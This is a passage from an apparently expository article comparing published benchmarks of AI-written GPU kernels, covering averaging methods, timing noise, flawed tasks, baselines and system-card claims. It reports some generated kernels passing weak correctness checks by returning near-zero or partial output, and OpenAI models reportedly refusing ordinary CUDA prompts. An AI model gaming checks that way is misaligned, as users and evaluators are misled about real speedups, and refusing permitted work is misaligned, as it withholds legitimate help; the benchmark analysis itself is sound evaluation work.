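| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47× | 7 | 40.9% | 5 | 93.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from third to last, and Gemini 3 Flash rises from sixth to third. The results by level show why:

| Level | Sonnet 4.6, mean | Gemini 3 Flash, mean | Sonnet 4.6, fast_1 | Gemini 3 Flash, fast_1 |
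|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58× | 0.28× | 36.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 0.57× | 0.65× | 48.5% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 0.77× | 0.76× | 30.0% | 26.0% |

The two metrics rank the models the same way within each level but differently overall. At Level 1, the two models beat the baseline about equally often, but Gemini's slow kernels are slow enough that its geometric mean is half of Sonnet's. This gap lowers Gemini's overall geometric mean but doesn't affect fast_1, so Gemini's lead at Level 2 decides the fast_1 ranking.

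Sonnet's last place on fast_1 is weak evidence that it is the worst model. With 247 tasks and a success rate near 40%, the standard error of fast_1 is about 3 percentage points. The five models below the top two span only 3.2 points, or about eight tasks.

The gap in geometric mean, 0.61× against 0.48×, is wider. But Gemini solved more tasks, and the extra ones may have lowered its average.

### Unsolved tasks

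Zhang and colleagues average only over solved tasks, which separates speed from correctness but can make a model that fails the hard tasks look better than it is.

*KernelGenBench* has an extreme example. On 50 operations from vLLM, a program for serving language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27b had an average speedup of 2.05× with one attempt per operation, while Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, averaged 1.02×. But Qwen solved only one of the 50 operations, and Claude Code solved 34. *KernelGenBench* warns against ranking methods by these averages for this reason.

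The effect can be large even when models solve most tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the error tolerance tenfold, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71 Level 1 tasks instead of 95, but its average speedup rose from 0.46× to 0.85×, which moved it from fifth place to joint second. The 24 tasks no longer counted must have averaged about 0.07×.

A system can also appear to get worse as it solves more tasks. Wang and colleagues followed GEAK, one of the agent systems in *KernelBenchX*, through several rounds of revision. The share of tasks it solved rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while its average speedup fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. In the first round of revision, newly solved tasks averaged 1.16×, compared with 1.58× for those it had already solved. Including the new tasks lowered the average, even though the user had more working kernels.

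Counting only the wins is even more selective. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* reports a median speedup of 1.235× for the best model's verified wins, on 22 of 56 tasks. If a user kept the original program for the other 34 tasks, the median over all 56 would be 1×.

Scoring a failure as zero doesn't work with a geometric mean, because a single zero makes the mean zero. A fairer comparison between two models averages speedups over only the tasks both solved and separately reports the share of tasks each solved. With many models, few tasks may be solved by all of them, and those will tend to be the easy ones.

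*D2K-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can turn expert designs into fast GPU kernels, reports its geometric mean only for models that solved all 26 tasks. It compares all models mainly by a separate performance score that covers all 26 tasks, and secondarily by a version of fast_p that counts a failed task as a miss. The baseline for both measures is the first correct kernel written by Claude Fable 5, so fast_1 here measures how often a model beats that kernel rather than PyTorch.

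### Counting a slower kernel as 1×

METR counts a task as 1× when none of the model's attempts beats the reference program, because a sensible user would keep the original kernel if the new one were slower. A model's average therefore cannot be below 1×. Under this rule, Kimi K2.6's 0.47× in the table above would become at least 1×.

Suppose a model's kernels are twice as fast as the baseline on half the tasks and half as fast on the other half. The geometric mean speedup of the kernels as written is 1×. It rises to 1.41× if the slow kernels count as 1×, which is the speedup a user gets by testing each kernel and using the baseline in place of the slow ones.

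Counting both failed tasks and slow kernels as 1× removes the incentive to fail a hard task rather than submit a slow kernel. But it hides how slow the bad kernels are, which matters if nobody will test them before use. Users have to run that test on their own GPU, since a kernel that is faster than the baseline on an A100 may be slower on an L20.

Raising slower results to 1× also stops random timing errors from cancelling out. If every new kernel is exactly as fast as the baseline and the measured ratio has a random error of 3%, the average is about 1× without this adjustment and about 1.012× with it. The difference is too small to affect a claimed speedup of 1.5×, but it could account for much of an average gain of 2%.

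### Taking the best of several attempts

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises quickly with the number of attempts. Researchers often estimate it with pass@k. If c of N kernels for a task are correct, the chance that a random set of k includes a correct one is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k kernels from N. With 5 correct kernels out of 20, pass@1 is 25% and pass@5 is 81%.

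In *KernelGenBench*, Opus 4.6 solved 41% of operations with one attempt and 57% with five. Its average speedup over the solved operations fell slightly, from 0.70× to 0.68×, so the speedup alone does not show the improvement.

More attempts can also produce faster kernels. In *KernelShift*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) had AI agents optimise kernels for Arm CPUs and recorded each agent's best result as it worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score was 23% to 25% higher after 100 tool calls than after 40. Most of that gain came from a few kernels that the agent restructured between roughly 40 and 60 calls.

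METR allowed most models 300 attempts per task, and their scores were still rising between the 200th and 300th attempts. OpenAI's o1 got only 40 attempts because it cost eight times as much to run. Comparing final scores therefore favors the cheaper models, although comparing scores at equal cost might be fair.

#### Lucky timings

Choosing the kernel with the fastest measured time selects partly for real speed and partly for lucky timing. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the observed performance of the best candidate is biased upwards, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

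Suppose every kernel a model writes is exactly as fast as the baseline, and each measured speedup has a random error of 1%. On average, the best of five kernels will have a measured speedup of 1.012×, and the best of 300 about 1.029×. Both count as wins under fast_1. METR reports the share of tasks with speedups above 2%, because smaller gains may be noise, but with errors of this size the best of 300 attempts would often pass that threshold too.

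In practice the bias is usually smaller, because kernels differ in speed by much more than 1%, so the one measured as fastest normally is the fastest. In *KernelShift*, re-timing the same code changed the score by 0.2%, while repeating the whole optimisation changed a typical kernel's score by 9.7%. When measurements are that precise, a best-of-k score mostly reflects lucky optimisation attempts, which do give the user a faster kernel.

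Measuring the winner again removes the bias from lucky timings. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) did this when selecting improvements to the software that lets a language model act as an agent. Three versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when selected, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. These scores are much noisier than most kernel timings, so the drops of 6% to 12% don't indicate how large the error is in kernel benchmarks.

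Another option is to report the expected result of k attempts instead of the best result from one set of attempts. *KEET* (2026), a system that uses language models to explain why GPU kernels are slow, uses speedup@k, a metric of this kind. It generates 20 kernels per task and estimates the expected speedup from a single attempt, so an exceptional kernel raises the score only in proportion to how often the model writes one.

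### Which tasks to include

Removing or repairing flawed tasks can change an average as much as changing the formula. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench's first three levels. (The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab puts the number at 43.) It removed tasks if:

- all the outputs were between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors could hide a wrong answer
- the outputs barely changed with new random inputs, so a program could store an answer and reuse it
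- the outputs were nearly uniform along one dimension, which makes a task unrealistically easy to optimise

Some of these tasks had a constant answer. For example, softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the mean of its output depends only on the length of the list. METR kept some other tasks by changing their weights or inputs.

For KernelBench v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired most such tasks and replaced only those it saw no way to fix. It replaced two tasks in Level 1. In Level 2, it reordered operations that cancelled each other out, such as a softmax over a single number, which always gives 1. It kept some of the redundant operations METR had objected to, because they reflect real use or test unusual cases.

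The repair missed some faults. The set that Zhang and colleagues tested still contained the three Level 2 tasks they excluded for always returning zero. One of these tasks replaces every positive number and then every negative number with zero, so only zeros remain.

Three other Level 2 tasks remain in the average because their output still depends on the input, even though the best models gained more than 10× on them by simplifying the algebra. If GPT-5.5 scored exactly 10× on all three, dropping them would lower its Level 2 average from 0.85× to about 0.79×.

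Lange and colleagues applied a much stricter filter, excluding the tasks they considered contaminated. Their system's average speedup on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2 was 3.13× before the exclusions and fell to 1.49× after them. They don't specify the type of average. If it is the arithmetic mean, two kernels they cite as exploits, with speedups of 51× and 124×, contribute almost 0.9 of the original 3.13.

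Their list of contaminated tasks includes 88 of the 200. The output checks resemble METR's, but most of the tasks are on the list only because Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the PyTorch program inefficient. These tasks include the GELU activation function, on which Zhang and colleagues credit GPT-5.5 with a genuine 8.5× speedup, and an ordinary matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU.

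The 1.49× average therefore probably leaves out some legitimate gains from fusion along with the fake ones. But an average that included every task with an inefficient reference would mostly measure how bad the PyTorch code was. Reporting both averages, as Lange and colleagues do, is better than choosing one.

Even valid tasks differ in how much room there is for improvement. In *KernelShift*, where the baseline is an expert's kernel, agents had smaller speedups on tasks with better expert kernels (a rank correlation of −0.69). On one normalisation task, the expert kernel was only 1.3 times as fast as unoptimised code, and the agents' median speedup over the expert kernel was 6.0×. On some matrix tasks, the expert kernels were 25 to 29 times as fast as unoptimised code, and the agents reached only 0.57× to 0.69× the expert kernels' speed. A benchmark with more tasks like the normalisation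 one would give the same agents a higher average.

An average can also give too much weight to operations tested on many input sizes. *KernelGenBench* takes the geometric mean over each operation's test cases first and then over operations. Otherwise an operation with 20 test cases would count 20 times as much as one with a single test case.

### Uncertainty

A single average doesn't show how much it would change if the evaluator timed the kernels again, asked the model for new ones or chose other tasks. The evaluator should report all three kinds of variation, because precise timing alone doesn't make the comparison between models precise.

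In *KernelShift*, Huang and colleagues repeated some experiments three times and found that a system's average score varied by 3% to 5%, so they treat systems within that margin of each other as tied.

The bootstrap estimates how much the average depends on the choice of tasks. It draws tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the average. The middle 95% of the averages from 10,000 such sets form a confidence interval. On 23 image-processing kernels, the best system averaged a 2.74× speedup, with an interval from 2.05× to 3.68×. The runner-up averaged 2.60×, with an interval from 2.01× to 3.38×.

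Two systems' intervals can overlap even when one system is better, because both may do well on the same easy tasks and badly on the same hard ones. A paired comparison removes much of this shared variation by calculating the difference between the two systems on each task. On the same 23 kernels, it separated the best system from 11 of the 13 others.

Someone who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark can ignore the variation that would come from choosing different tasks, but still needs to account for the variation between repeated runs. Claims about how well a model writes kernels in general need to account for both.

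*KernelGenBench* ran most of its agents only once, because the whole study already cost about $20,000, and it advises caution about differences in success rate below 5 percentage points. The main results tables in Zhang et al. and Wang et al. contain no confidence intervals.

If speedups typically vary by a factor of two around their geometric mean, the 95% interval for an average over 100 tasks extends roughly 15% either way. An average of 0.60× would then have an interval from 0.52× to 0.69×. At Level 2, five of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged between 0.57× and 0.65×, so their order could easily change on another 100 tasks of the same kind. Publishing the result for every kernel, including failures, would let readers compare models task by task and recalculate the scores with a different type of average.

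## Published comparisons between models and developers

Two published speedups often differ in baseline, GPU, timing method and averaging method, so the gap between them may have little to do with the models. Even the same models can score very differently when the procedure changes, as a METR study from February 2025 illustrates.

### METR's agent and the original KernelBench kernels

METR, which studies how far AI systems can automate AI research, started with the kernels from the original KernelBench study. Taking the best of seven models' kernels on each task gave an average speedup of 1.05×. METR then ran three of the same models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) in its own agent, KernelAgent, and the average rose to 1.81×.

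METR describes the second result as 15 times higher, but that ratio compares the gains (81% and 5%) instead of the speedups. A typical program went from taking about 95% of the reference time to about 55%.

Several things changed between the two results:

| | Original KernelBench attempts | METR's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | minimal | search that builds on earlier attempts |
| Attempts per task | apparently one per model | 300 per model, or 40 for o1 |
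| Language | CUDA inside PyTorch | PyTorch, Triton or CUDA |
| Cost per task | under $1 | up to $35 per agent |
| Timing function | KernelBench's own | `do_bench`, from Triton |
| GPU | L40S | H100 |

METR also changed the task set, removing flawed tasks and adding 14 based on newer systems, such as the language model DeepSeek-V3 and the video generator Hunyuan Video. These changes make both of METR's figures hard to compare with Stanford's published scores. They don't explain the gap between METR's two figures, because METR calculated the 1.05× on the same revised set and tried to reproduce the original prompts for the new tasks.

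METR attributes the improvement mainly to the agent and to better prompts. KernelAgent runs eight attempts at a time. When one finishes, the agent picks a starting point for the next from the finished attempts and the reference program, based partly on their speed. It also gives Triton and CUDA documentation to the model.

This explanation is plausible, but METR didn't test the changes one at a time. The 1.05× speedup probably reflects about seven attempts per task, while the 1.81× speedup is the best of up to 640. More attempts would have raised the average even with a simpler agent. METR also doesn't say whether it retimed the original kernels on the H100. The GPU and the timing function are unlikely to explain most of the gap, though, because Ouyang and colleagues found only modest differences between the L40S and the H100 for the same kernels.

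The study is strong evidence that the original scores understated the models' abilities. In KernelAgent, each model sped up 69% to 95% of the tasks by more than 2%.

#### METR's comparison with compiled code

METR also compared the models with PyTorch's built-in tools. It tried torch.compile, CUDA graphs, and the older TorchScript compiler, combined each with lower-precision 16-bit arithmetic, and took the best result. This baseline is harder to beat than torch.compile alone.

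METR plots the results but doesn't give the compiled speedup in the text. It says the original KernelBench kernels implied a smaller speedup than torch.compile, and that a better agent greatly improves on them. The agent's 1.81× speedup is relative to the eager reference program, not a compiler.

METR warns that KernelBench's reference programs are written in naive PyTorch instead of highly optimised CUDA. It thinks this makes the benchmark much easier, and more representative of small research groups than of large-scale applications. METR estimates that leading labs spend about five engineer-years optimising each model architecture for use. Its agents couldn't adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written attention kernel, to new constraints.

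The choice of baseline also affects METR's estimate of when optimisation pays for itself. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the cost of the search breaks even after an average of 27 hours of computing on an H100, assuming the user would otherwise run the original program. If compilation made a program 1.4 times as fast as the original and the agent made it 1.81 times as fast, the agent would save only about a third as much time over the compiled program as over the original, and the break-even point would move to roughly 75 hours.

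#### Newer models and more attempts

OpenAI's o3-mini, then new, reached a 1.81× speedup on its own, matching the best results of the three older models combined. This is good evidence of progress, because o3-mini had at most 300 attempts per task and the older models had up to 640 between them.

Taking the best kernel from all the models gave a 2.01× speedup. METR presents this as a large increase over models released three months earlier, but part of the increase comes from adding another model's attempts to the pool. Adding a model can raise the pool's score but cannot lower it, even if that model is worse than the others.

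METR then fine-tuned the older model, GPT-4o, on 1,200 of the best kernels its agents had written for the first three levels. This closed almost all of the gap with o3-mini on the 14 new tasks. The result is uncertain with so few tasks, but it suggests that a modest amount of specialised training can matter as much as the choice of model.

### CUDA Agent and KernelBench-Verified

Two papers from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions. *CUDA Agent*, by Dai, Wu and colleagues, reports that their system beat torch.compile on every task at KernelBench's first two levels and on 92% of tasks at the third. Zhang and colleagues found that no model averaged a speedup above 1× over eager PyTorch with TF32.

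The first set of percentages comes from the abstract of *CUDA Agent*, but the paper's results table lists 97%, 100% and 90%. The table is probably right, because its figures match the paper's overall rate of 96.8%.

To build CUDA Agent, Dai and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University used reinforcement learning to train Seed1.6, a ByteDance language model, on 6,000 kernel-writing tasks. The trained model profiles the PyTorch program, writes CUDA code, compiles and tests it, and revises it in response to errors and timings. It can take up to 200 turns per task and is scored on the kernel with the largest speedup over torch.compile in the whole run.

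| | *CUDA Agent* | *KernelBench-Verified* |
|---|---|---|
| System | one model trained to write CUDA, plus five others | seven general-purpose models |
| Feedback | up to 200 turns with errors and timings | none |
| Kernel scored | best of the whole run | fastest of five |
| Baseline | eager PyTorch and torch.compile, mode not stated | eager PyTorch |
| Baseline precision | not stated | TF32 |
| GPU | H20 | H200 |
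| Correctness tests | five random inputs, tolerance 0.01 | four kinds of input, tolerance 0.001 |
| Main result | share of tasks faster than torch.compile | geometric mean speedup |

Dai and colleagues also ran other models in the same agent loop, including Seed1.6 before its CUDA training. These are the results over all 250 tasks, with geometric means that cover only solved tasks:

| Model | Beat eager | Beat compiled | Speedup over eager | Speedup over compiled |
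|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Agent | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.60× | 2.11× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.4% | 66.4% | 1.99× | 1.46× |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.6% | 69.6% | 1.92× | 1.42× |
| Seed1.6 | 43.6% | 27.2% | 0.95× | 0.69× |
| Kimi K2 | 40.8% | 22.8% | 0.93× | 0.66× |
| GLM 4.6 | 44.8% | 19.2% | 0.78× | 0.57× |

The two papers don't conflict. Kernels written by Claude Opus 4.5 were nearly twice as fast as eager PyTorch in this test, while those written by the newer Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.60× in the test by Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic's models are unlikely to have become three times worse at writing kernels, so most of the difference must come from how the tests were run. Zhang and colleagues cite CUDA Agent as evidence that repeated feedback improves speed and correctness.

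Neither paper shows how much each difference in procedure matters. Giving GPT-5.5 up to 200 turns under the rules of *KernelBench-Verified* would measure the effect of feedback. Running CUDA Agent's finished kernels through the stricter tests, with TF32 enabled for both the kernels and the baseline, would show how many of its wins remain.

#### Doubts about CUDA Agent's baseline

The results in *CUDA Agent* are inconsistent. Dividing a system's speedup over eager mode by its speedup over compiled code gives the compiler's speedup over eager mode. This ratio should therefore be nearly the same for two systems that solved nearly the same tasks.

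The Level 2 results for Claude Opus 4.5 and CUDA Agent imply different gains from compiling PyTorch. Each gain is the model's speedup over eager PyTorch divided by its speedup over compiled PyTorch. It is 2.24/1.60, or 1.40×, for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 98 of the 100 tasks, and 3.27/2.80, or 1.17×, for CUDA Agent, which solved all 100. Two extra tasks can't plausibly account for this gap, so the baseline times probably differed between the two evaluations. If the eager times are right and compilation actually made PyTorch 1.40 times as fast, CUDA Agent's speedup over compiled code would be about 2.3× instead of 2.80×.

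Numerical precision is another possible source of error. The agent's instructions list FP16 and TF32 among the optimisations to try, but Dai and colleagues don't say whether the baseline could use TF32 for matrix multiplication. One of their examples, a block of the ResNet image network, ran 3.59 times as fast as with torch.compile. The new program lets its convolutions use tensor cores, but also folds the normalisation steps into the convolution weights and fuses several operations.

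The same program turns on both of PyTorch's TF32 switches when it starts and turns both off when it finishes. The convolution switch is on by default, so this doesn't restore the original setting. If the harness then timed the reference program in the same process, the baseline's convolutions would have run in FP32, which is slower. Dai and colleagues don't describe the order of the timings or whether each program ran in its own process, so this may not have happened.

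These doubts are probably too small to reverse the result. On the H200, turning on TF32 made eager PyTorch about 1.9 times as fast at Level 2. Dividing the corrected 2.3× by 1.9 still leaves about 1.2×. This estimate is rough. Compiled programs spend more of their time on matrix multiplication, so they could gain more from TF32, but the H20 has much slower tensor cores and would probably gain less.

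#### What the training contributes

The comparison between CUDA Agent and Seed1.6 is more convincing than either system's score alone, because both used the same agent loop. Training raised the average speedup over eager PyTorch from 0.95× to 2.60× and the share of solved tasks from 74% to 98.8%. A version trained only to write a kernel in a single turn averaged 0.89×, so learning to use feedback seems to account for most of the gain.

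During training, Dai and colleagues gave the model a fixed reward for beating eager mode by more than 5%, and a larger one for also beating compiled code by that margin. When they used the raw speedup as the reward instead, the average speedup over compiled code was 1.25×, compared with 2.11× with the fixed rewards. They explain that raw speedups contain outliers and favour tasks that are easy to accelerate.

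The gap between CUDA Agent and Claude or Gemini partly reflects this specialised training. About 84% of the training tasks combine two PyTorch operations, much like the tasks in KernelBench's Level 2, where CUDA Agent did best. Dai and colleagues removed training tasks whose code closely resembled a test task. This prevents direct copying, but the model still gets a lot of practice on similar problems. They chose not to compare their results with *CUDA-L1* because its developers trained on KernelBench's own tasks.

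The comparison does not include OpenAI's models. Dai and colleagues report that GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 consistently declined to answer prompts about CUDA. Other researchers have obtained kernels from OpenAI's models, so the refusals may depend on the prompt.

### GPT-5.6 against the fastest of three baselines

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (September 2026) used a stricter speed comparison than either paper, requiring a kernel to beat the fastest of the three baselines described earlier. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and three models with downloadable weights to write Triton kernels for the first 60 tasks of KernelBench's Level 1, and ran everything in BF16 on A100s.

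The researchers then tested each apparent speedup again in a separate process. Twenty-two of GPT-5.6's kernels passed, with a median speedup of 1.235× and a maximum of 3.057×. Re-timing eliminated three claims, but the paper reports 22 faster kernels both before and after verification, so the original number of claims is unclear.

The new tests also caught wrong answers that KernelBench accepts. In one softmax task, each correct output is about 0.0000025, while the tolerance in BF16 is 0.01, so an output of all zeros passes. One kernel that wrote only 0.3% of its output had an apparent speedup of 283×. Another, with a speedup of 1.741×, applied softmax to short pieces of each row instead of the whole row. The researchers believed for two days that this kernel was their best result.

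They excluded four tasks with this fault, leaving 56. Their replacement test measures the error relative to the magnitude of the correct output, so an output of all zeros fails. It also checks properties that a correct answer must have, such as each softmax row summing to 1.

The 1.235× speedup is much lower than CUDA Agent's 1.87× over compiled code at Level 1, but it is the median of the winning kernels only, while the 1.87× averages all correct kernels, including those slower than the baseline. CUDA Agent also had up to 200 turns of feedback, and its baseline may have been slower. CUDA Agent wrote CUDA on an H20, while GPT-5.6 wrote Triton on an A100.

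Feedback doesn't always help as much as it did for CUDA Agent. In a separate experiment in the same study, the researchers asked a model to speed up 11 working kernels over two rounds, and the overall speedup was 1.000×. The model returned one kernel unchanged even though it was 67 times slower than the baseline.

The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute speedups, because all the models were tested on the same tasks and hardware, against the same baselines. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of tasks and had 22 verified speedups. The best open-weight model tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reached 30.4% after three rounds and had three verified speedups. The gap is far too large for timing noise to explain. But the results don't show how GPT-5.6 compares with the best open-weight models of 2026, because the open-weight models tested were much older and smaller.

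The programming language also affects these comparisons. A smaller Qwen model solved none of the tasks in CUDA and 10.7% in Triton, with everything else unchanged. Most of its CUDA attempts failed to compile because of errors in the C++ code surrounding the kernel. Comparing one model's CUDA kernels with another's Triton kernels could therefore mostly measure how familiar each model is with its language.

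#### The share of running time that new kernels can affect

Even a verified speedup may save little time in a complete program. If an operation takes a share s of the running time and a new kernel makes it σ times as fast, the program saves s × (1 − 1/σ) of its time. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* found that the replaceable share in the workloads it profiled ranged from 8.9% for a language model with 70 billion parameters to 58.2% for a recommendation system. The researchers assumed that new kernels would beat the baseline for 41.7% of the replaceable work, with a speedup of 1.552×, which would save 1.32% of the language model's running time and 8.63% of the recommendation system's. Those assumptions come from 12 recommendation tasks, so they fit the recommendation system better than the language model. With GPT-5.6's Level 1 results (39.3% and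 1.235×), the saving for the language model would be about 0.7%.

### Kernel results from AI developers

AI developers test their own models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. System cards are currently a poor source of kernel comparisons, partly because some of the tests are too easy for the strongest models.

Anthropic did not run its automated AI research tasks on Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model and Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model with different safeguards. Recent models had already passed the highest human baselines on many of the tasks, so the results no longer had much influence on Anthropic's risk assessment.

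A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of the pace of research and found none. That doubling is unrelated to a 2× kernel speedup, which might affect only one operation in one program.

Outside the card, the training company Data Science Dojo says Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 achieved a 2.5× speedup when optimising GPU kernels for deep learning models. Data Science Dojo's one-sentence summary doesn't give the baseline, GPU, number of attempts or pass threshold. A 2.5× speedup over eager PyTorch would be close to CUDA Agent's average, but the same speedup over kernels that experts had already tuned would be far more impressive.

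Data Science Dojo also reports a 69.61× speedup for the earlier Mythos 5 on a task to speed up the training of a small AI model. That figure applies to a whole training program rather than a kernel, and it depends heavily on how slow the original program was. The 69.61× and 2.5× figures therefore don't show that Anthropic's newer model is worse at optimisation.

Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR tested it on a related task, a version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model did markedly better than Anthropic's previous models. METR concluded that it is especially strong on tasks with a clear numerical score and plenty of feedback, and kernel optimisation has both. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model on similar tasks, in which case the improvement may not carry over fully to other research work.

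Scores from different system cards may not be comparable even when they come from the same developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against directly comparing its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI also had to correct Astra's published scores on a medical benchmark after finding a configuration error. Kernel scores are vulnerable to the same problems, and a software update can also change the baseline.

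Comparisons between developers are also difficult because each company assesses risk under its own rules. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, includes machine learning research among its four main risk areas. Two companies could both report a 3× kernel speedup under such frameworks, but the results may not be comparable unless they used the same tasks and baseline.

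### Comparisons within and between developers

A comparison between two models from the same developer is sound when one evaluator runs both under the same conditions. The results for Seed1.6 before and after its CUDA training differ greatly and meet this standard, apart from the doubts about the baseline. METR's comparison of o3-mini with o1 is less even because o1 had only 40 attempts.

Results from different papers aren't directly comparable, even when the models share a developer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 averaged a 0.93× speedup over eager PyTorch in *CUDA Agent*, and the newer Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.47× in *KernelBench-Verified*. As with the Claude models, the apparent decline can't be separated from the effects of the loss of feedback, the faster baseline and the stricter tests.

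Even within a single experiment, a newer version of a model may not be consistently better than the previous one. In the BF16 test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 solved more Level 2 tasks than Opus 4.7 (75.3% against 60.8%) and had a higher average speedup (0.98× against 0.81×), but it was worse on both measures at Level 3.

Comparisons between developers can be as sound as comparisons within a series if the models take the same test. GPT-5.5 had the highest average speedup of the seven models at all three levels, in both TF32 and BF16. The BF16 result is stronger evidence because it avoids the possible mismatch in TF32 settings. At Level 2, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.24×. They solved almost the same share of tasks (84.5% and 85.6%), so missing tasks probably don't explain the gap.

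GPT-5.5 achieved this at a medium reasoning setting, while the Claude and Gemini models used high. Zhang and colleagues left each model at its default setting to match what a typical user would get, so their results don't show which model would write the fastest kernels with equal computing time or money.

The lower rankings are much less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a 1.08× speedup at Level 2 in BF16, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 0.98×, but it solved only 38.1% of the tasks. Opus 4.8 solved nearly twice as many, and the additional tasks may have been harder to speed up.

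In the agent loop that Dai and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost tied. Claude had a slightly higher average speedup over compiled code, while Gemini beat compiled code on eight more of the 250 tasks (3.2 percentage points). Another run could easily reverse that gap in task count.
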